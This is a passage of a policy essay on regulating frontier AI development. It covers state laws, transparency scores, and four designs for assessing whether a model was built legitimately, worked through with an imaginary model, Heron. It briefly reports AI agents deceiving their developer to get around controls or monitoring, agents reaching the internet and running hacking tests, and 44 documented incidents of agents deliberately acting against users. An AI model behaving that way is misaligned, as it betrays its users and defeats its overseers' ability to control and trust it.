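The law covers internal use more directly than most laws do. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office keeps these summaries confidential. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

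It is doubtful whether the 2026 break-ins would count as critical safety incidents. Most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and there is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might fit this, depending on what they concealed. Claude Opus 4.7 probably would not, because its internet connection was already open.

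California does not require developers to cover data, labour or electricity in the report they publish with a new model. An older state law requires them to post documentation about the training data of generative AI systems. California, like the EU, therefore deals with training data and risk in separate documents, neither of which has to mention wages.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), reports that Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Both laws, like California's, focus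 on safety rather than on how developers obtain data or treat workers. The audits could still matter for development because auditors can see company records that outsiders cannot, although checking a safety framework gives them no reason to examine the payroll.

### What developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

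Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left only nine unchanged. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gave figures for the energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. The researchers collected the information on Anthropic and five other companies themselves, so they may have missed some of what those companies had published.

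Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. They were more willing to publish tests of abilities and risks, much as in the system cards. Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they revealed more about matters such as their rules for users. These scores date from before the Commission could enforce the Act, so later editions may show a larger effect.

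IBM's score suggests that a commercial developer can disclose far more than its rivals do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources used to build models. Their customers may ask more questions. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, which is a good reason to consider making disclosure compulsory.

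### Keeping safety assessment narrow

A safety assessment that covers only a model's dangers gives a clear answer to one question. If testers call the model safe, a hospital knows that they found no unacceptable danger. If that single verdict also covered how the model was developed, good wages for the people who worked on it could offset a worrying result in a biology test. Combining the two could also delay urgent tests, since a team with three weeks to test whether a model helps people make weapons cannot spend two of them reviewing contracts for the books used in training.

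Other laws are hard to rely on because they often work slowly or do not apply. Getty could not sue in London over training that happened abroad, and the turbines in Southaven ran for more than a year before a judge rejected xAI's main excuse. Victims may also not know they have a claim. The patient whose letter is inside Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is unlikely to find out unless someone types the letter's opening line.

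Defenders of the narrow design can answer that these are reasons to fix the other laws. Regulators could decide on permits faster, and governments could let people sue over training done abroad. Safety testers could also help without judging whether a model was built legitimately. A simple rule could require them to notify the data protection authority if they see a real patient's diagnosis in a model's answer.

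That rule would be useful, but only when the wrongdoing shows up in the model's behaviour. No safety test would reveal Heron's unpaid overtime, so a tester would have nothing to report. The narrow design is therefore adequate when victims know what happened and can get a quick remedy, but weak when the only evidence is inside the company.

### Publishing facts about development with the safety results

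Disclosure would give outsiders some of that evidence. A developer could add a page to its system card listing the main data sources and how it obtained them, the labelling companies and the lowest hourly pay in each country, and the power plants that supplied the electricity. It could also report any break-ins during testing. OpenAI could have disclosed the Kenyan labellers who worked on its filter, and their pay, in a single line.

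This disclosure would cost little and would not stop anyone from releasing a model. It would help the people best placed to act, because authors could look for their publishers, journalists could contact workers, and buyers could compare developers. The writers who sued Anthropic learned about its downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi only through the lawsuit.

Chaturvedi and colleagues state the main objection to a disclosure rule: "Transparency without accountability is publication without consequence". Readers might ignore a disclosure of low wages, as many American start-ups ignored the accusations about Chinese models. A disclosure rule also penalizes honest developers. A developer that admits to downloading pirated books will probably be sued, while one that writes "publicly available data" may not be.

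Accurate disclosure of how a model was developed would need a penalty for lying and some chance of detection. California already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and could extend that rule to statements about development. Inspectors could check a few randomly chosen developers each year. The rule would also have to define terms such as "public data", so that developers could not apply that term to a shadow library.

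A compulsory disclosure rule should cover suppliers as well. The transparency index generally gives companies credit for naming the supplier that holds the missing information. That is reasonable for a voluntary survey, but if a compulsory rule allowed the same, OpenAI could have met its duty by naming Sama. Genuine trade secrets, such as the exact mixture of data, could go into a confidential annex for regulators. The existence of a data source, or the pay of the people who labelled it, is much harder to defend as a secret.

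### Making release depend on a legitimacy review

A review that can delay release has more force than a disclosure rule, because it applies when the developer has the most to lose. Suppose Heron's forty data workers are owed €100,000 in overtime, and each week of delay costs the developer €2 million in sales. The developer will probably pay within days, whereas a lawsuit could take years. Reviewers would work separately from the safety testers, and a model would need approval from both, so a good result in one assessment could not offset a bad result in the other. American drug regulation has a similar condition for foreign trials.

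But reviewers would often have to apply law that judges have not settled. Judges in California disagreed about whether competing books written by AI count against a developer, and courts in London and Munich disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy. A review board with a month to resolve such questions would either make up the law or block every model until the appeals were over. Developers might respond by releasing first in countries without a review.

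A standard can also be so demanding that nothing meets it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software and data that meet conditions such as protecting privacy and doing no harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alliance had not recognised any AI system under its standard. This is weak evidence, because the alliance is still adapting the standard to AI and requires openness that many commercial developers would not accept. A voluntary label that nobody earns does little damage, but a compulsory review with the same result would keep every new model off the market.

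Supporters could limit the review to a short list of clear wrongs, such as forced labour, unpaid wages, theft, and data from a source that a court has already found unlawful. Reviewers would leave disputed questions, including most arguments about fair use, to the courts. They could also approve a model with conditions, such as requiring the developer to pay the workers before release and remove certain data from the next version. Such a review would miss many wrongs, but it would be fast and predictable enough to fit into a release schedule.

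### Extending the assessment to the whole of development

Disclosure and a review before release both come after the developer has built the model, but an assessment that starts earlier can prevent the harm. If an assessor finds the clinic's letters before training, engineers can delete them in an afternoon instead of retraining the model. An early assessment would also cover hacking tests, which can hurt outsiders even if the developer never releases the model.

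Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require leading developers to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

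Evaluators inside OpenAI might have recognised the warning signs in May, when agents first reached the internet, and stopped the hacking tests before July. But Amodei's proposal extends the assessment over more of a model's life without adding many new subjects. It mainly covers dangerous abilities and the speed of progress, so an evaluator could do everything he suggests inside Anthropic for a year without asking where the company got its books.

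*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. A rich company can easily accommodate resident evaluators, but a start-up may be unable to afford them. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt start-ups, which would address much of that complaint.

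Other critics worry that companies would write weak rules for themselves. In October, safety advocates criticised a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. The November outline differs from the bill, but lawmakers have good reason to write such rules themselves instead of adopting a developer's draft.

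A broader version would add copyright, privacy, labour and pollution to the safety assessment, but would risk covering everything badly. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) used nine headings, including privacy, fairness, lawfulness and environmental wellbeing, to assess AI systems at a multinational company with more than 50 business units. Staff struggled to turn the principles into everyday practice, units applied them differently, and responsibility for overseeing risks was inconsistent.

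That company mostly used AI for jobs such as recommending products and forecasting sales, and its independent units made coordination unusually hard. Coordination should be easier for an AI developer with one main model, but one team still should not try to judge everything. It would be better to set checkpoints before data collection, training and testing, with a specialist at each. A privacy lawyer would check the data and a labour inspector the contracts, and the safety team would still decide whether the model was dangerous.

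### Heron under the four designs

Heron is below every safety threshold, but building it wronged the patient whose letter it memorised, the vaccine maker whose stolen notebooks it was trained on, and the forty data workers who never got the overtime pay and counselling they were promised. The table assumes that the developer answers honestly and the inspectors do their jobs.

| Design | Patient | Vaccine maker | Data workers | Release |
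|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow assessment | Letter stays in Heron | May never learn of the theft | Have to sue | On time |
| Disclosure | Letter stays unless the developer knows about it | Can trace the notebooks and sue | Can use the published facts in a claim | On time |
| Legitimacy review | Developer blocks the letter and leaves it out of the next model | Agrees compensation, or the developer retrains | Paid before release | Late |
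| Assessment of all development | Developer deletes the letter before training | Notebooks returned before training | Paid during the work | Perhaps slightly late |

Searching the data would make the biggest difference for the patient, because the developer does not know that the crawler copied the letters, and even an honest disclosure would not mention them. The workers gain most from the designs that could delay the release or that check pay while the work is going on.

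The assessment of all development would also make Heron less dangerous, because the model would never learn from the notebooks. Without them, its score on questions about growing viruses would be about a sixth lower. The legitimacy review would lower the score only if the developer had to retrain the model, not if the vaccine maker accepted compensation. Amodei's version might lower it too, if an evaluator noticed unusually detailed virology in the training data, but it would probably leave the letter in place and the workers unpaid.

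If the developer is dishonest, disclosure might achieve no more than the narrow assessment. The two more demanding designs would then depend on what the inspectors could find on their own.

### Evidence for an auditor

Auditors would need much more than access to a finished model. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what they did, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already granted unusual access. For a report in May 2026, they gave METR their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

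To check how a model was developed, an auditor would also need download logs, contracts, payslips, power bills and permits. Some of these are easy to check. For example, forty workers employed for eight months would have 320 monthly payslips, which one person could read in a few days. The auditor should also speak to the workers without a manager in the room, because payslips don't record whether counselling took place.

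Training data is much harder to check. Suppose Heron's training set contains 3 billion documents, including 3,000 of the clinic's letters. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one letter. A classifier could search every document, but if it found all the letters and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other documents, it would return about 303,000 results, only 1 per cent of them from the clinic. If the developer had kept the documents' web addresses, sorting the results by address would quickly reveal the letters in this case, because thousands of results would come from the same server.

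Record-keeping therefore matters as much as access. Signatories of the EU code must keep their model documentation for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A law could require developers to keep download logs and suppliers' contracts for the same period, and make missing records a violation in their own right. Otherwise a developer could avoid an adverse finding by deleting the evidence.

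### Who would judge

Developers know their own models best, but they have the most to gain from approving them. Outside safety testers are more independent, but few are qualified to rule on employment contracts or copyright. Existing regulators have the expertise, though each covers only part of the problem and some have performed poorly, as Mississippi's did in handling xAI's turbines.

The most practical answer is to let each authority judge its own subject and have one public body collect the results before release. That body would check that the right people had investigated, that they had seen the records they asked for, and that no clear wrong on the short list remained unresolved. It would not need to decide whether Heron infringed copyright. Developers could pay for the audits through a fee, but the public body should choose the auditors, because an auditor who depends on a developer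 for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Employees are another source of evidence. California's SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. An engineer who reported pirated books or unpaid labellers would have to rely on the state's older protections for employees who report illegal conduct. A law on legitimacy should protect that engineer explicitly, since staff may be the only people who know where the training data came from.

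### When a useful model might outweigh a wrong

Developers can remedy many wrongs and still release a useful product. Heron's developer can pay its workers and release Heron on the same day. A developer can also arrange treatment for injured labellers or compensate a hacked company without delaying a release. The question of whether a model's benefits outweigh a wrong arises only when remedying the wrong would mean delaying, changing or withdrawing the model.

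The argument for counting benefits is that withholding a useful model harms people who did nothing wrong. Suppose Heron catches medication errors, which makes it worth €60 million a year more to patients and hospitals than the best alternative. It would be hard to tell those patients that they can't benefit from Heron because a contractor stole some notebooks, especially if the vaccine maker would accept compensation.

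The argument against letting a model's benefits offset wrongs in its development is that benefits would excuse almost anything. The most capable models are usually the most useful, and the richest developers tend to build them, so those developers would have the best excuses. Developers could also deliberately break the law early on, counting on the product staying in use once hospitals depended on it.

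Both sides can agree that it is fairer to compare deploying Heron now with deploying a retrained version later. If the developer could retrain it without the notebooks in four months, the public would lose €20 million in benefits by waiting, rather than the model's whole value. The developer's own retraining costs should count for less, because it could have avoided them by checking the contractor. They matter mainly if they are high enough to make the developer abandon Heron.

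Benefits should carry even less weight if the developer acted deliberately or the wrong is continuing. Nobody should weigh a few months of convenience against forced labour, for example, and the EU's ban on products made with forced labour has no exception for useful products. For lesser wrongs, a regulator could allow temporary use where patients need the model, and require the developer to give up the profits from that period. The decision should be public, and the regulator should make it because the developer would be judging its own case.

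### Models already on the market

The AI Act gives providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, they do not have to retrain such a model or make it unlearn data if that is not feasible. They must disclose and justify any gaps in the required information.

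Giving developers of older models extra time to comply is sensible for duties that did not exist when they trained the models. Developers cannot produce records they did not keep, and withdrawing an older model abruptly would hurt its users. But copyright and data protection law did exist then, so the extra time should not excuse piracy or the unlawful use of personal data. Developers may also rush to release models just before a deadline for new rules. A government could discourage this by applying the rules to any older model that its developer substantially updates after the deadline.

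The EU code lets a developer judge a new model's safety against that of a model released before the code's safety chapter came out, if the developer knows the older model well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Years of use without a disaster provide some evidence that a model is safe, but almost none that it was built legitimately. Anthropic's downloads from LibGen, for example, stayed hidden for years while the company sold Claude.

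An exemption for an old model should also cover only that model. Developers often use existing models to write training data for new ones, so an exempt model could pass on what it learned from unlawful data. A developer that uses an exempt model in this way should have to disclose this and show that it is not repeating the wrong, for example by licensing the books it previously pirated.

A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing a model's weights and to warn known users, but it cannot practically recall the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can still compensate the people it wronged.
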